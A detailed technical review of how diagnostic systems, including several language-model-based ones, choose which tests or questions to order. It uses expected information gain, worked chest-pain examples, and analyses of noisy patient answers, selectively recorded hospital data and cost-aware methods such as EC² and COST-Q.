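Planning two steps ahead would be enough to correct the first choice. With three contexts, the most informative single measurement at the start yields 0.218 nats. Once the context is known, the best measurement in the right block yields 0.900 nats, more than any two-step plan that starts with a measurement.

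Two-step planning is also feasible for a moderate number of panels. With 30 yes-or-no panels, a program must calculate the gain from each of the 29 remaining panels after each of the two possible results of every first panel. This adds 1,740 calculations to the original 30. A third step would add about 97,000 more.

#### What happened in the experiments

The experiments used five contexts. A reinforcement-learning method called OL learned to check the context consistently, though not always first, and it did best when the budget was small. JAFA, another reinforcement-learning method, never checked the context and did worse. AACO beat the greedy methods without checking the context. It starts with the test that reduces the loss most on its own, and the context alone doesn't reduce the loss, so AACO can't begin with it.

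On the real datasets, the greedy methods were often among the best. Planning had a clear advantage on the HIV trial and on images of clothing when methods could set their own stopping point, and AACO did well on both. The reinforcement-learning methods generally did worse than AACO, except for JAFA on predicting deaths in intensive care. Many also had results that varied widely between runs, especially the version of ODIN that trains partly on simulated cases.

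When every case had the same hard budget, planning had less of an advantage. A static method was then among the best on the diabetes, bank marketing and intensive care mortality datasets, so even choosing tests case by case brought little benefit there. *DISC*, by Li, Duan and colleagues, similarly cites earlier work in describing reinforcement learning as hard to train and not consistently better than static selection.

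Better tuning might help the reinforcement-learning methods. Schütz and colleagues mostly kept the settings from the original papers and gave each of these methods the same amount of training, although they say some might have benefited from more.

Most of the experiments also involve single measurements rather than panels. Designers of a triage system that orders panels can avoid some failures of greedy selection by grouping tests that are informative only together, such as the two findings in the exclusive-or case. Grouping helps less with a question like "which leg?", which is useful because it helps choose the next panel, so a system with many such questions has more reason to look a second step ahead.

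## Where the probabilities come from

Every score so far has come from the invented chest-pain table. To calculate EIG for a real patient, a system needs two models. A result model predicts what an unordered panel would show, given the results so far. A diagnosis model turns any partial set of results into a belief. The table serves as both models and uses the same numbers for each, so their outputs always agree. Many working systems use two separate models, whose outputs may conflict.

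### Four sources

Experts can write the probabilities down in a Bayesian network, a diagram of diagnoses, symptoms and test results. Arrows run from each item to the items that depend on it, and every item has a table of probabilities. The chest-pain table is a very small network, with an arrow from the diagnosis to each panel. If both panels included a question about breathlessness, the expert would add breathlessness as a separate item between the diagnosis and the panels, to avoid counting one complaint twice. Doctors can check every number, but the tables grow quickly. A yes-or-no result that depends on which of 21 diagnoses is true needs 21 probabilities, or 168 if it also depends on three other yes-or-no findings.

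A program can instead learn the probabilities from patient records. In 2019, Ma and colleagues published EDDI, which uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a record into a few hidden numbers and learns to rebuild the record from them. EDDI's version accepts incomplete records, so it can generate plausible values for the missing results. EDDI then picks the measurement with the highest EIG. Bingham describes EDDI as the earlier method closest to his own, which adds prices and a budget. His program uses a similar network as the result model and a separate classifier as the diagnosis model.

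DIME, which Gadgil and colleagues published in 2024, estimates the gain without simulating any results. During training, the program reveals one test result from a stored record and measures the change in the diagnosis model's loss, which is −ln of the probability given to the true diagnosis. A positive infection panel lowers the loss from 1.386 to 0.372 for a chest-pain patient with pneumonia, but raises it from 0.357 to 1.421 for one with a strain. The average fall over all patients and results is 0.216 nats, which is the panel's EIG. A second network learns to predict this average from the results so far, and can then score panels almost instantly. However, the doctor has no simulated results to inspect, and the average equals the EIG only if the diagnosis model's probabilities are correct.

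Large language models can supply probabilities without any patient records, because their training text includes a great deal of medicine. A system can prompt a model to simulate a test result or to state the probability of a disease. But its answers to separate prompts may not be consistent with each other.

### Estimating EIG by simulation

When a panel has too many possible results to list, the program draws a sample of them. Bingham's estimator works like this:

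1. Give the results so far to the diagnosis model and calculate the entropy of its belief.
2. Use the result model to simulate a complete set of results for one affordable panel.
3. Add the simulated results to the real ones, run the diagnosis model again and calculate the new entropy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 K times and average the new entropies.
5. Subtract this average from the entropy in step 1 to get the estimated EIG.
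6. Subtract λ × price to get the panel's score, then do the same for every other affordable panel.

If K is 10 and three of the ten simulated infection panels are positive, the estimate is 0.746 − (0.3 × 0.784 + 0.7 × 0.427) = 0.212 nats, close to the true value of 0.216. The table shows how each part of the procedure could make the estimate worse.

| Source of error | Example for the infection panel | Estimated EIG | Do more samples help? |
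|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Five of ten simulated panels are positive | 0.141 | Yes |
| Result model | It puts the chance of a positive at 40% instead of 29% | 0.177 | No |
| Diagnosis model | After a negative, it gives strain 95%, pneumonia 3% and embolism 2% | 0.354 | No |

Sampling error halves when the number of samples quadruples. In Bingham's experiment with normally distributed measurements, the error was 0.053 nats with 5 samples, 0.017 with 50 and 0.008 with 200. His theoretical upper limit on the error is much higher, at more than half a nat for 21 diagnoses and 50 samples. On hospital records, varying the number of samples from 5 to 50 affected the system's performance less than retraining with a different random seed.

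Bingham also bounds the error from the result model, using the divergence between the true and predicted chances of each result. In the table's example, the bound is 0.126 nats and the actual error is 0.039 nats. He gives no bound for the diagnosis model, although its errors can do the most damage. The overconfident model in the table overstates the infection panel's value. After a negative result, it also understates the value of further testing, giving the clot panel an EIG of 0.021 nats instead of 0.043.

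#### When errors change no choice

An error in a score matters only if it changes what the system does. Suppose every estimated score is within ε (epsilon) of the true one. Bingham proves that the system makes the same choices as it would with perfect scores if, at every step, the best option's true score is more than 2ε higher than every alternative's. Stopping counts as an option with a score of zero. Errors can lower the best option's score by at most ε and raise another option's by at most ε, so the best option still scores highest. Since every choice stays the same, errors can't build up from one step to the next.

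At λ = 0.005, the infection panel initially scores 0.166 higher than stopping, so errors below 0.083 can't change the choice. After a negative result, stopping scores only 0.032 higher than the clot panel, so the errors must stay below 0.016. With 50 simulated results, the clot panel's EIG has a typical sampling error of about 0.030, which causes the system to order the panel for about one in seven such patients even though stopping has the higher exact score. For a panel with only two possible results, the program can avoid sampling error by weighting both results by their probabilities.

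A hospital can't check this condition because ε includes the diagnosis model's unknown error. But it can test the model's calibration on patients whose diagnoses it knows. A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 20% probability of a disease, about 20% have it.

### ACTMED

ACTMED, which Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, uses a language model for both jobs. It considers one disease at a time:

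1. A script writes the patient's known facts as a short description, and the language model gives the probability of the disease as a number between 0 and 1.
2. For each remaining test, the language model simulates ten plausible results.
3. The program adds each simulated result to the description, and the language model gives a new probability.
4. The program averages the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the ten new probabilities from the original one.
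5. It divides this average by the logarithm of the test's cost and recommends the test with the highest score.
6. A clinician reviews the recommendation, and the real result goes into the description for the next round.

Scoring one test takes about 20 seconds. The hepatitis data include ten tests, so the first recommendation would take over three minutes unless the requests ran in parallel.

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues compared simulated results with real ones and found that the distributions were similar when GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini ran the simulations. But this comparison was across whole groups of patients, while EIG depends on simulating the right range of results for each patient. Weaker models failed more obviously. BioMistral-7B produced fractional numbers of pregnancies, and LLaMA-70B often gave the same value in all ten simulations. LLaMA-70B diagnosed hepatitis C correctly in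 70% of patients with ACTMED's choice of tests, compared with 79% when it had every result.

#### Dividing by the logarithm of cost

Dividing by the logarithm of cost causes problems for cheap tests. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so a $1 test has no defined score. A test that costs less than $1 has a negative score, which falls further as the test becomes more informative. Just above $1, the score is far too high. A $1.10 questionnaire that yields 0.030 nats scores 0.315, while the $10 infection panel scores 0.094. If the hospital enters the same prices in cents, the scores become 0.006 and 0.031, and the infection panel ranks higher.

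The logarithm makes cost matter too little at high prices. A $500 test gets the same score as a $50 test if it provides only 59% more information. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues gave every test the same cost in their experiments, so their results provide no evidence about this part of the method.

#### The stopping rule

ACTMED treats a probability of 50% as the line between "yes" and "no". To decide whether to continue testing, it calculates the divergence that would result if the current probability moved part of the way towards 50%. A strictness setting determines how far the probability moves in this calculation. ACTMED orders another test only if the test's expected divergence is at least as large.

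For a patient with a 20% probability of disease, a setting of 0.3 moves the belief to 29%, and a test must have an expected divergence of at least 0.023 nats. A setting of 0.7 moves it to 41% and raises the requirement to 0.115. (The printed formula would make higher settings less strict, but the reported numbers of tests fit the version given here.)

This rule is unsafe for rare, dangerous diseases. After the negative infection panel, the chest-pain patient has a 4.2% probability of embolism. At a setting of 0.5, a test would need an expected divergence of about 0.30 nats. Even a perfect test for embolism would provide only 0.175, so ACTMED would stop testing.

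#### Results for three diseases

The researchers tried ACTMED on 157 patients assessed for chronic kidney disease, 112 people (half with hepatitis C), and 768 women of Pima heritage assessed for diabetes. Each method could order three tests per patient. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses with GPT-4o, averaged over five runs.

| How the tests were chosen | Kidney disease | Hepatitis C | Diabetes |
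|---|---|---|---|
| Every available result | 100.0 | 80.7 | 59.2 |
| Three at random | 99.5 | 65.7 | 58.1 |
| The same three for everybody | 99.9 | 75.7 | 54.8 |
| Three by the language model's own judgment | 99.9 | 72.9 | 55.0 |
| Three by ACTMED | 99.9 | 83.9 | 66.8 |

The kidney task is too easy to distinguish the methods. ACTMED has a clear advantage on hepatitis, though the sample is small. The diabetes result is weaker than it looks. About 35% of the women had diabetes, so answering "no" every time would be right for about 65% of them. That is almost as accurate as ACTMED with GPT-4o and more accurate than ACTMED with GPT-4o-mini, which scored 56.9%.

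ACTMED also did better on diabetes with three results than the language model did with all of them. Poor calibration is a more likely explanation than Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues' suggestion that careful selection removes misleading information. GPT-4o gave women without diabetes an average risk of 55%, so it wrongly classified many of them as diabetic, and its risk estimates tended to rise as it received more results. The estimates were slightly better at ranking women with diabetes above those without when they used every result (0.815, where 1 is perfect) than when they used ACTMED's selection (0.803). Fewer tests may have helped mainly by keeping inflated risks below the 50% cutoff.

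With the stopping rule at its least strict setting, GPT-4o ordered an average of 1.4 tests for kidney disease, 2.7 for hepatitis and 2.3 for diabetes. At the strictest setting, the averages were 1.0, 2.3 and 1.7. Accuracy changed little. The largest drop was for hepatitis, from 83.9% to 81.6%.

Three experienced clinicians and two senior medical students also reviewed ACTMED's choices and judged 94.5% of the tests and resulting changes in risk to be reasonable. The paper counts 450 decisions because each of the five people reviewed the same 90. The reviewers didn't assess the other methods' choices, so the figure can't show that ACTMED's were better, and a reasonable choice may not be the best one available.

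### Divergence or entropy?

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues prefer divergence to entropy partly because it led to more accurate diagnoses. With GPT-4o, accuracy was 83.9% against 77.0% for hepatitis, and 68.2% against 67.3% for diabetes. (This comparison gives a slightly higher diabetes figure for ACTMED than the main results do.)

As shown earlier, both methods give a test the same expected score if the posteriors average to the prior. For a single disease, let p be the current probability and m the average probability after the simulated results. Subtracting one formula from the other gives:

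Divergence score − entropy score = (m − p) × ln[(1 − p) / p]

If the beliefs are coherent, m equals p on average, though the scores can still differ by chance with only ten simulated results. But the beliefs in an example from the paper's appendix are incoherent. The patient's initial probability of kidney disease is 20%. A high creatinine result raises it to 65%, and a normal result raises it to 22%, but a coherent belief can't rise after every possible result. Both results also increase entropy, so the entropy score is negative however likely each one is, while the reported divergence score is 0.134.

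ACTMED's own instructions may cause such inconsistencies, because they ask for a balance between patients with and without the disease to get varied results. Suppose a disease has a probability (p) of 10% and a test has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. The test's true EIG is 0.146 nats. If half the simulated results come from patients with the disease, positives are far too common and the average probability after the test (m) is 26%. The entropy score becomes −0.054, and the divergence score becomes 0.289, almost twice the true value. Divergence still ranks this test above a useless one, which may explain why it performed better, but neither score is correct. A program can detect the problem by comparing m with p, without knowing any patient's true diagnosis.

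Divergence can also be preferable when beliefs are coherent, because it can be less sensitive to sampling error. With ten simulated results, the clot panel's entropy score has a typical error of 0.065 nats at the start, which is larger than the panel's expected information gain of 0.054 nats. The divergence score has a typical error of 0.003 nats. For the infection panel, both scores have a typical error of about 0.05 nats.

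Researchers have tested language models for coherence outside medicine. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) uses the statistical term "martingale property" for the condition that beliefs do not shift systematically. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) measured whether a model's initial belief predicted how that belief would change during reasoning. It should not, but it often did when models forecast events, considered contested opinions or predicted decisions on academic papers. Initial beliefs tended to become more extreme, and where the true answers were known, this was associated with lower accuracy. The measure would miss a model that raised every probability by the same amount, so developers should also check the average change in belief.

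### Starting from the diagnoses

A language model can give different probabilities depending on the order of the questions. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) compares two orders. In the first, the model simulates a result and then estimates the diagnosis, as in ACTMED. In the second, it lists possible diagnoses and then estimates the chance of each result under each one, as in the chest-pain table. The second order guarantees that, within each calculation, the posteriors average to the prior.

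They tested both methods in the game 20 Questions, where a player identifies something by asking yes-or-no questions. With GPT-4o, the program identified 93% of animals, 86% of celebrities and 64% of objects when it started from the possible answers, and 70%, 55% and 26% when it simulated replies first. The language model often proposed answers that contradicted earlier replies, so the program removed those answers before choosing the next question. Without this check, it identified only 25% of the animals.

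These results may not carry over to laboratory tests. Choudhury and colleagues recommend estimating probabilities for either the thing to be identified or the reply, whichever is simpler. In 20 Questions the reply is simpler, but in ACTMED the diagnosis is simpler, because it is only "yes" or "no" while a laboratory result can take many values. Choudhury and colleagues' program also treats all remaining possibilities as equally likely, which would give the chest-pain patient a one-in-three chance of embolism, so a medical version would need realistic priors.

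Other researchers train language models to choose informative questions directly. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) notes that an explicit prior and model of the results let designers account for existing knowledge and measurement noise. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) studies how to build such a model and use information gain as the training reward.

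### Choosing questions for the patient

Two recent systems apply information gain to individual questions. *MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to list five possible diagnoses with a confidence score for each. The model then writes questions that might favour a less likely diagnosis over the leading one, and one question that explores conditions not on the list. For each question, it predicts the list of diagnoses after a "yes" and after a "no".

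MedClarify gives the two answers equal weight, however likely each one is. Suppose one in five patients with an embolism would answer "yes" to a question, and no other patients would. Then 1% of our chest-pain patients would say "yes", and the question's EIG is 0.031 nats. Equal weights would give it an EIG of 0.385 nats, which is higher than the infection panel's correct score.

Information gain makes up half of MedClarify's score. Another 35% rewards questions whose two answers lead to unrelated diseases, and the last 15% rewards keeping a broad range of diagnoses open, which partly works against information gain. After each real answer, the system updates its probabilities with Bayes' rule and slightly flattens them to limit overconfidence. It stops after ten questions, or earlier if one diagnosis is far enough ahead.

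Wong and colleagues tested it on 469 published cases with simulated patients. When the system started with only demographics and the main symptom, its top diagnosis was correct 5.7 percentage points more often than when the same language model chose questions without a score. It also asked fewer questions, averaging 8.96 instead of 9.81. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.16, which is still too wide for a stopping rule that relies on 97% confidence.

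*MedKGI* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) takes the links between diseases and symptoms from a medical knowledge graph, a database of connected facts. A language model proposes diseases, and the program calculates which of their symptoms would be most informative to ask about. The graph records which symptoms a disease can cause but not how often, so the program gives each of a disease's symptoms the same probability, one divided by the number of symptoms. If the graph lists 20 symptoms for embolism, breathlessness gets a probability of 5%, however common it really is. The prior probability of each disease is based on how similar its name is in meaning to the names of the symptoms, so it doesn't reflect how common the disease is.

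Even these crude probabilities helped to choose questions. With the small language model Qwen3-8B, MedKGI diagnosed 69.8% of cases correctly on one benchmark, in an average of 9.1 rounds of dialogue. Choosing symptoms at random gave 31.1% in 19.3 rounds, and choosing those with the most links in the graph gave 47.2% in 17.5. Inaccurate probabilities can be good enough for choosing a question as long as the best one still ranks first, but deciding whether a 4.2% risk of embolism is low enough to send a patient home requires an accurate probability.

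## Noisy symptoms and selectively recorded tests

Even a well-built model gives wrong probabilities if patients misreport their symptoms or the records it learned from are misleading. Five kinds of error need different remedies:

- Random misreporting: a patient gives a wrong answer by chance and might answer correctly the next time.
- Persistent error: the same patient gives the same wrong answer every time, perhaps because they have forgotten an illness or want to hide it.
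- Vague wording: the answer is neither a clear "yes" nor a clear "no".
- Wrong labels: a training record contains the wrong diagnosis.
- Selective recording: a result is missing because the clinician saw no need for the test.

Misreporting can make an answer almost useless. *VeriSim* (2026), a framework for simulating patients who communicate poorly, cites a comparison of patients' recall with brain scans, in which recall had a sensitivity of only 17.4% for past strokes. If a patient has a 10% chance of a past stroke and says "no", the chance falls only to about 8.4%, even if nobody reports a stroke they didn't have.

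Published surveys rarely report how often a patient's answer to a given question is wrong, which is the error rate required to model noisy symptoms. *MedDialBench* (2026) cites findings that 60 to 81% of patients report withholding relevant information from clinicians, and that exaggeration or fabrication occurs in 15 to 50% of clinical assessments, depending on the setting. These are percentages of patients and assessments, so they can't be used directly as error rates for individual answers.

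A program that forces vague answers into "yes" or "no" can get the probabilities wrong. According to *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), real patients often describe symptoms in unspecific terms and omit important details unless someone asks. Suppose a chest-pain patient's answers are too vague to score the infection panel, and that this is equally common in all three conditions. The probability of pneumonia should stay at 25%, but a program that records the panel as negative will lower it to 7.0%. Treating "unclear" as a third possible result with its own probabilities would be safer.

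Wrong labels are harder to detect. If doctors miss one in five embolisms and record them as muscle strain, a model trained on those records will estimate the probability of embolism after a negative infection panel as 3.4%, when the correct figure is 4.2%. A calibration test on the same records would not reveal the error, because it would use the same wrong labels.

### When one result in ten is wrong

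Suppose an error flips one in ten infection-panel results, whatever the diagnosis. If p is the chance of a positive result without errors, the chance of a recorded positive is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p).

| | No errors | One in ten flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a positive: muscle strain | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Chance of a positive: pneumonia | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Chance of a positive: embolism | 0.40 | 0.42 |
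| EIG (nats) | 0.216 | 0.128 |
| Probability of pneumonia after a positive | 69.0% | 55.7% |
| Probability of pneumonia after a negative | 7.0% | 9.7% |

A system that accounts for the error rate uses the right-hand column. At λ = 0.005 it still orders the panel, with a score of 0.078, but gives the result less weight. A system that doesn't account for the errors uses the left-hand column, so it overestimates the panel's value and then gives the result too much weight.

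The errors reduce the panel's value for deciding on antibiotics even more than they reduce its EIG. Antibiotics are worth giving when the probability of pneumonia is above 10%, and a negative result now leaves the patient just below that threshold. As a result, the panel's value for this decision falls from 0.21 to about 0.02 units, while its EIG falls by about 40%. With an error rate above about 11%, the probability of pneumonia would stay above 10% after either result, and the panel would have no value for this decision. At an error rate of 15%, the correct probability after a negative result is 11.2%, so a system that still calculates 7.0% would wrongly withhold treatment.

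The effect of errors also depends on their direction. If one in ten positives is recorded as a negative but every negative is recorded correctly, the EIG is 0.181 nats and the probability of pneumonia after a negative result is 9.5%. If one in ten negatives is recorded as a positive instead, the EIG is lower, at 0.161 nats, but the probability of pneumonia after a negative result is the same as it was without errors. A model should therefore have separate error rates for symptoms that patients wrongly deny and symptoms that they wrongly report.

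### Asking again

Repeating a query helps if each answer has an independent 10% chance of error, but not if the error is persistent, because then the second answer always matches the first.

| Number of times asked | EIG, random error | EIG, persistent error | Pneumonia if all negative, random error | Pneumonia if all negative, persistent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.128 | 0.128 | 9.7% | 9.7% |
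| 2 | 0.167 | 0.128 | 7.4% | 9.7% |
| 3 | 0.191 | 0.128 | 7.1% | 9.7% |

With random error, repeating the panel raises the EIG toward 0.216 nats but never above it, because a patient with pneumonia can have a truly negative panel. A second panel has an EIG of 0.082 nats after a positive result but only 0.016 after a negative one, so at $10 a panel and λ = 0.005, the system would repeat only positives. If the second result contradicts the first, the patient's probabilities return to their original values.

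A system that mistakes persistent error for random error becomes overconfident. After two negative answers, it estimates the probability of pneumonia at 7.4%, when the correct value is 9.7%. The error is larger if the system treats the repeats as separate tests that are independent given the diagnosis. Its estimate then falls to 3.4% after two negative answers and 1.1% after three, although the patient has only repeated the same answer.

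Repeating questions also underestimates the error rate when some errors are persistent. If each answer to a yes-or-no question has a 10% chance of random error, two answers disagree 18% of the time, and a developer can calculate the error rate from that disagreement. Persistent errors produce no disagreement, so a questionnaire full of them looks reliable. To find them, a developer has to compare the answers with another source, such as a scan or a pharmacy record.

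Rewording the question may help a little. If the patient repeats the earlier answer half the time and otherwise answers afresh with a 10% chance of error, the second question adds 0.016 nats, less than half of the 0.038 that an independent repeat would add. A patient who hides heavy drinking will probably hide it however the nurse phrases the question, so a measurement that doesn't depend on the patient's account is a better choice than another question.

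### Methods with guarantees under noise

*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) treats test errors as part of the unknown state. In the simplest example, exactly one of a patient's N test results is wrong, but it isn't known which. The method makes N copies of each diagnosis, each with a different result flipped. The system has to find the right diagnosis but doesn't need to identify the true copy. If any two diagnoses differ on at least three tests, a single wrong result can't make them look identical. The errors stay fixed for each patient, so the method suits persistent error. It also allows errors on different tests to occur together.

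Often, even every available test leaves some doubt about the diagnosis. Golovin and colleagues then aim for the decision that the doctor would make after seeing all the results. Their algorithm, EC², works as follows:

1. List every possible complete set of results and the best decision for each.
2. Link every two sets that lead to different decisions, and give the link a weight equal to the product of their probabilities.
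3. For each test, calculate how much weight its result would remove on average. A result removes a link when it rules out the set at either end.
4. Run the test that removes the most weight per dollar, and repeat until no links remain.

For the chest-pain patient, only the clot panel's result decides between a scan and discharge. EC² therefore chooses the $15 clot panel and then stops. That panel removes 0.0157 of weight per dollar, compared with 0.0150 for the infection panel. EIG for the diagnosis would have started with the infection panel.

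Golovin and colleagues prove that the average cost of EC² is at most 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times that of the cheapest policy that reaches the same decisions, where p is the probability of the least likely combination of a diagnosis and a set of results it can produce. In the chest-pain example, that combination is an embolism with a positive infection panel and a negative clot panel. Its probability is 0.001, so the bound is 14.8 times the lowest average cost. This bound is no help in the example, where both panels together cost only $25, but it matters more when there are hundreds of tests.

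#### The case against plain information gain

They also construct an example in which information gain does very badly. In medical terms, suppose there are 1,024 equally likely diagnoses, and half of all patients answer ordinary questions truthfully while the other half reverse every answer. One control question reveals which kind of patient is answering, and ten yes-or-no questions then identify the diagnosis, for a total of 11.

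A greedy system never finds this plan. The control question reveals nothing about the diagnosis, so its EIG is zero. Each of the ten ordinary questions also has an EIG of zero, because a "yes" could mean either yes or no. The system instead tests for one diagnosis at a time, which takes about 512 tests on average. Choosing each test by its immediate value of information fails in the same way. EC² is guaranteed to need at most 179 tests on average.

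Real patients may have a milder form of this problem than reversing every answer. For example, they may misunderstand the nurse or tend to play down pain. Checking for this, like asking which leg hurts, is useful mainly because it makes later questions more informative. A system that looks two steps ahead can account for this benefit only if its model includes the patient's reliability.

In less extreme conditions, information gain performs reasonably well. Golovin and colleagues simulated 1,000 people whose noisy choices between gambles followed one of four economic theories, and compared methods for identifying the theory. A fast approximation of EC² did best, information gain beat choosing tests at random, and immediate value of information did worse than random. When the theories' parameters were also uncertain, information gain did slightly better than the EC² approximation. None of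 these experiments involved patients.

*Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (Chen, Hassani and Krause, 2017) addresses cases where the target remains uncertain even after all tests have been run, so EC² can't remove all the links between competing diagnoses. Its algorithm, ECED, has guarantees for these cases, including when tests depend on each other given the diagnosis. But all these guarantees assume that the model describes the errors correctly, so none applies if a hospital believes that 2% of answers are wrong and the true figure is 10%.

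### Noise in symptom datasets

Researchers often test systems that choose which questions to ask a patient on *DDXPlus* (2022), a dataset of about 1.3 million simulated patients covering 49 diseases. A program chooses a disease for each patient, then draws symptoms and medical history using probabilities from a medical knowledge base. Apart from some linked questions, it treats the findings as independent given the disease.

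The program also changes how common the diseases are. It raises any rate below 10% to 10% and lowers any rate above 100% to 100%. A disease with a rate of 50% should be 500 times as common as one with a rate of 0.1%, but in the dataset it is only five times as common. This gives developers enough cases of rare diseases to train on. But a triage system that took its prior probabilities from DDXPlus would assign rare diseases far too high a probability.

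DDXPlus contains natural variation, since patients with the same disease have different symptoms. The program also shifts pain ratings and similar scores by up to three points. But DDXPlus describes no step in which a patient forgets, hides or invents a symptom. The independence assumption also makes the task easier, because wrongly treating related symptoms as separate evidence does little harm to a system's results.

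High scores on DDXPlus are therefore weak evidence about patients who misreport. In *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025), general and medical language models diagnosed 81 to 95% of DDXPlus cases correctly. *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (2026) tests a planning method on 490 cases from the dataset, and each question reveals the recorded finding. Wang and colleagues, who tested MedKGI on other cases, acknowledge that their simulated patients were cooperative and coherent, while real patients may underreport stigmatised symptoms or misremember them.

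#### Tests with added noise

*DynamicDx* (2026), a benchmark that combines video of a patient with a medical history, directly tests the effect of wrong answers. It flips a chosen share of the answers, changing "yes" to "no" and "no" or "unknown" to "yes". The model then orders investigations and gives a diagnosis. With 80% of the answers flipped, every model was less accurate, and ordering more investigations did not make up for the lost accuracy, even though the investigation results were correct.

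An 80% error rate is far from normal practice. A system that knows the rate would find 80% easier to handle than 50%, because it could reverse the answers. For the infection panel, the EIG is 0.069 nats at an error rate of either 20% or 80%, and zero at 50%. The test shows what happens when models trust answers they should doubt. The researchers also kept the questions fixed, so the models had no chance to notice a contradiction and ask about it. Results at error rates of 5 to 20%, with follow-up questions allowed, would be more useful to a hospital.

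VeriSim and MedDialBench both let researchers control the type of communication problem. VeriSim has six kinds of noise, including poor recall, limited health literacy and anxiety. A language model writes the patient's reply, then VeriSim checks the reply against medical references and rewrites it if it fails. MedDialBench varies five aspects of the patient's behaviour, such as how much they disclose and how clearly they express themselves. Each test changes only one or two of these aspects, which makes it easier to tell which problem caused a wrong diagnosis.

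Simulated patients may still be too alike. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared patients simulated by 17 language models with real people who had the same total score on psychiatric questionnaires. The simulated patients' answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less. On most questionnaires, they reported nearly every symptom at a middling level, so they rarely tested whether a system could recognise that a symptom was absent. Giving the models real symptom profiles reduced the problem.

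Language models are known to handle absent symptoms poorly in diagnosis. For *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026), five medical reviewers examined 130 cases in which a finding from DDXPlus strongly influenced a language model's diagnosis. They judged 111 of these uses valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid, and the invalid uses were concentrated among findings that the patient had denied or didn't have. The researchers deliberately selected strong influences, so 11 in 130 is not an overall error rate.

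Developers can add random error to DDXPlus by choosing at random whether to flip an answer each time the system asks a question. They can add persistent error by flipping some of a patient's answers once and keeping them. A system that improves by repeating questions under random error should stop repeating them under persistent error.

### Tests that doctors chose not to order

Using real hospital records avoids the need for artificial patients, but the test results in them are recorded selectively. Doctors order tests for patients who seem to need them, so patients with a result on file differ from those without one.

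Suppose 1,000 patients have chest pain. Of the 200 who are breathless, 30 have an embolism, and of the other 800, 20 do. Doctors order the clot panel for all the breathless patients and for a representative 80 of the others, two of whom have an embolism. A program trained only on the patients who had the panel would estimate the embolism rate among chest-pain patients as 32 in 280, or 11.4%. The true rate is 50 in 1,000, or 5%.

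Inverse probability weighting corrects this by weighting each tested patient by one divided by their chance of getting the test. The 80 patients had a one-in-ten chance, so each counts ten times and together they represent all 800. The weighted total is 30 + 20 = 50 embolisms among 1,000 patients, which is correct.

The correction fails if doctors act on something nobody recorded. If they picked the 80 because those patients looked pale, the group might include six embolisms instead of two, and the weighted estimate would be 9%. The correction also fails if no patient without breathlessness ever gets the panel, because then there is nobody to give extra weight. Large weights also make estimates unstable. One extra embolism among the 80 would raise the estimate from 5% to 6%.

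Selective recording can also mislead a model because the existence of a result is itself a clue. In this example, knowing only that a doctor ordered the clot panel raises the probability of embolism from 5% to 11.4%. That clue disappears once a computer system orders the tests. *Learning-To-Measure* (2025) warns that models that ignore missing data and don't calibrate their uncertainty tend to reproduce the existing pattern of missing tests.

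#### Doubly robust Q-learning

*Cost-optimal Sequential Testing via Doubly Robust Q-learning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses weighting to learn which tests to order and when to stop. Its method, COST-Q, estimates how much a further test would change the sum of prediction loss and test cost. The test is worth ordering if it would lower that sum. Like an exact planner, COST-Q works backwards from the last decision.

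Records only show this change for patients who had the test. COST-Q therefore uses one model to predict the change and another to estimate the chance that doctors would order the test. It combines them like this:

Adjusted change = predicted change + w × (observed change − predicted change)

The weight w is zero for patients who did not get the test, and one divided by the estimated chance of getting it for those who did. Suppose the chance is 25%, the predicted change is −0.03 and the true average change is −0.05. The estimate is −0.03 for untested patients and averages −0.03 + 4 × (−0.02) = −0.11 for tested patients. The overall average is 0.75 × −0.03 + 0.25 × −0.11 = −0.05, so the weights have corrected the prediction. If the prediction had been right and the weight wrong, the term in brackets would have averaged zero and the overall average would still have been correct. The method is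 called "doubly robust" because only one of the two models needs to be right.

The weights depend on the order of the tests. A doctor who orders a urine test after seeing a blood test result has different information from one who orders them the other way round, even though both end up with the same two results. COST-Q therefore calculates separate weights for each order. It also fits the two models on one part of the data and applies them to another, so that they don't fit the noise in a patient's own record.

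The method's two main assumptions are that doctors' orders depend only on information in the record and that every option has some chance of being chosen for every kind of patient. Double robustness doesn't protect against violations of either. Zhou and colleagues also treat test costs as fixed and known.

The COST-Q study included 743 men with signs of possible prostate cancer, 151 of whom had clinically significant cancer. Every man already had a risk score from routine information. COST-Q could add a blood test at a cost of 0.012, a urine test at 0.024, or both. The table shows average results for the 222 men held out for evaluation.

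| Policy | Prediction loss | Test cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further tests | 0.470 | 0 | 0.470 |
| Both tests for everybody | 0.392 | 0.036 | 0.428 |
| Learned from complete records only | 0.432 | 0.027 | 0.459 |
| COST-Q | 0.393 | 0.029 | 0.421 |

COST-Q predicted about as well as giving everyone both tests, at 20% lower cost. With a threshold meant to catch 90% of significant cancers, about 59% of the men without such a cancer could have avoided a biopsy. But the threshold came from the training data, and the reported figures imply that it caught only about 86% of these cancers in the test group.

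COST-Q's advantage over other methods is less certain. When Zhou and colleagues compared the methods at equal spending, COST-Q ranked men with and without significant cancer only slightly better than the method trained on complete records (0.818 against 0.809, where 1 is perfect). This difference of 0.009 is smaller than the 0.033 difference between COST-Q's score here and its score in the main analysis (0.851). An ordinary regression on all three measurements also had a lower total loss than COST-Q, though it required both tests for every man and ranked the men less well.

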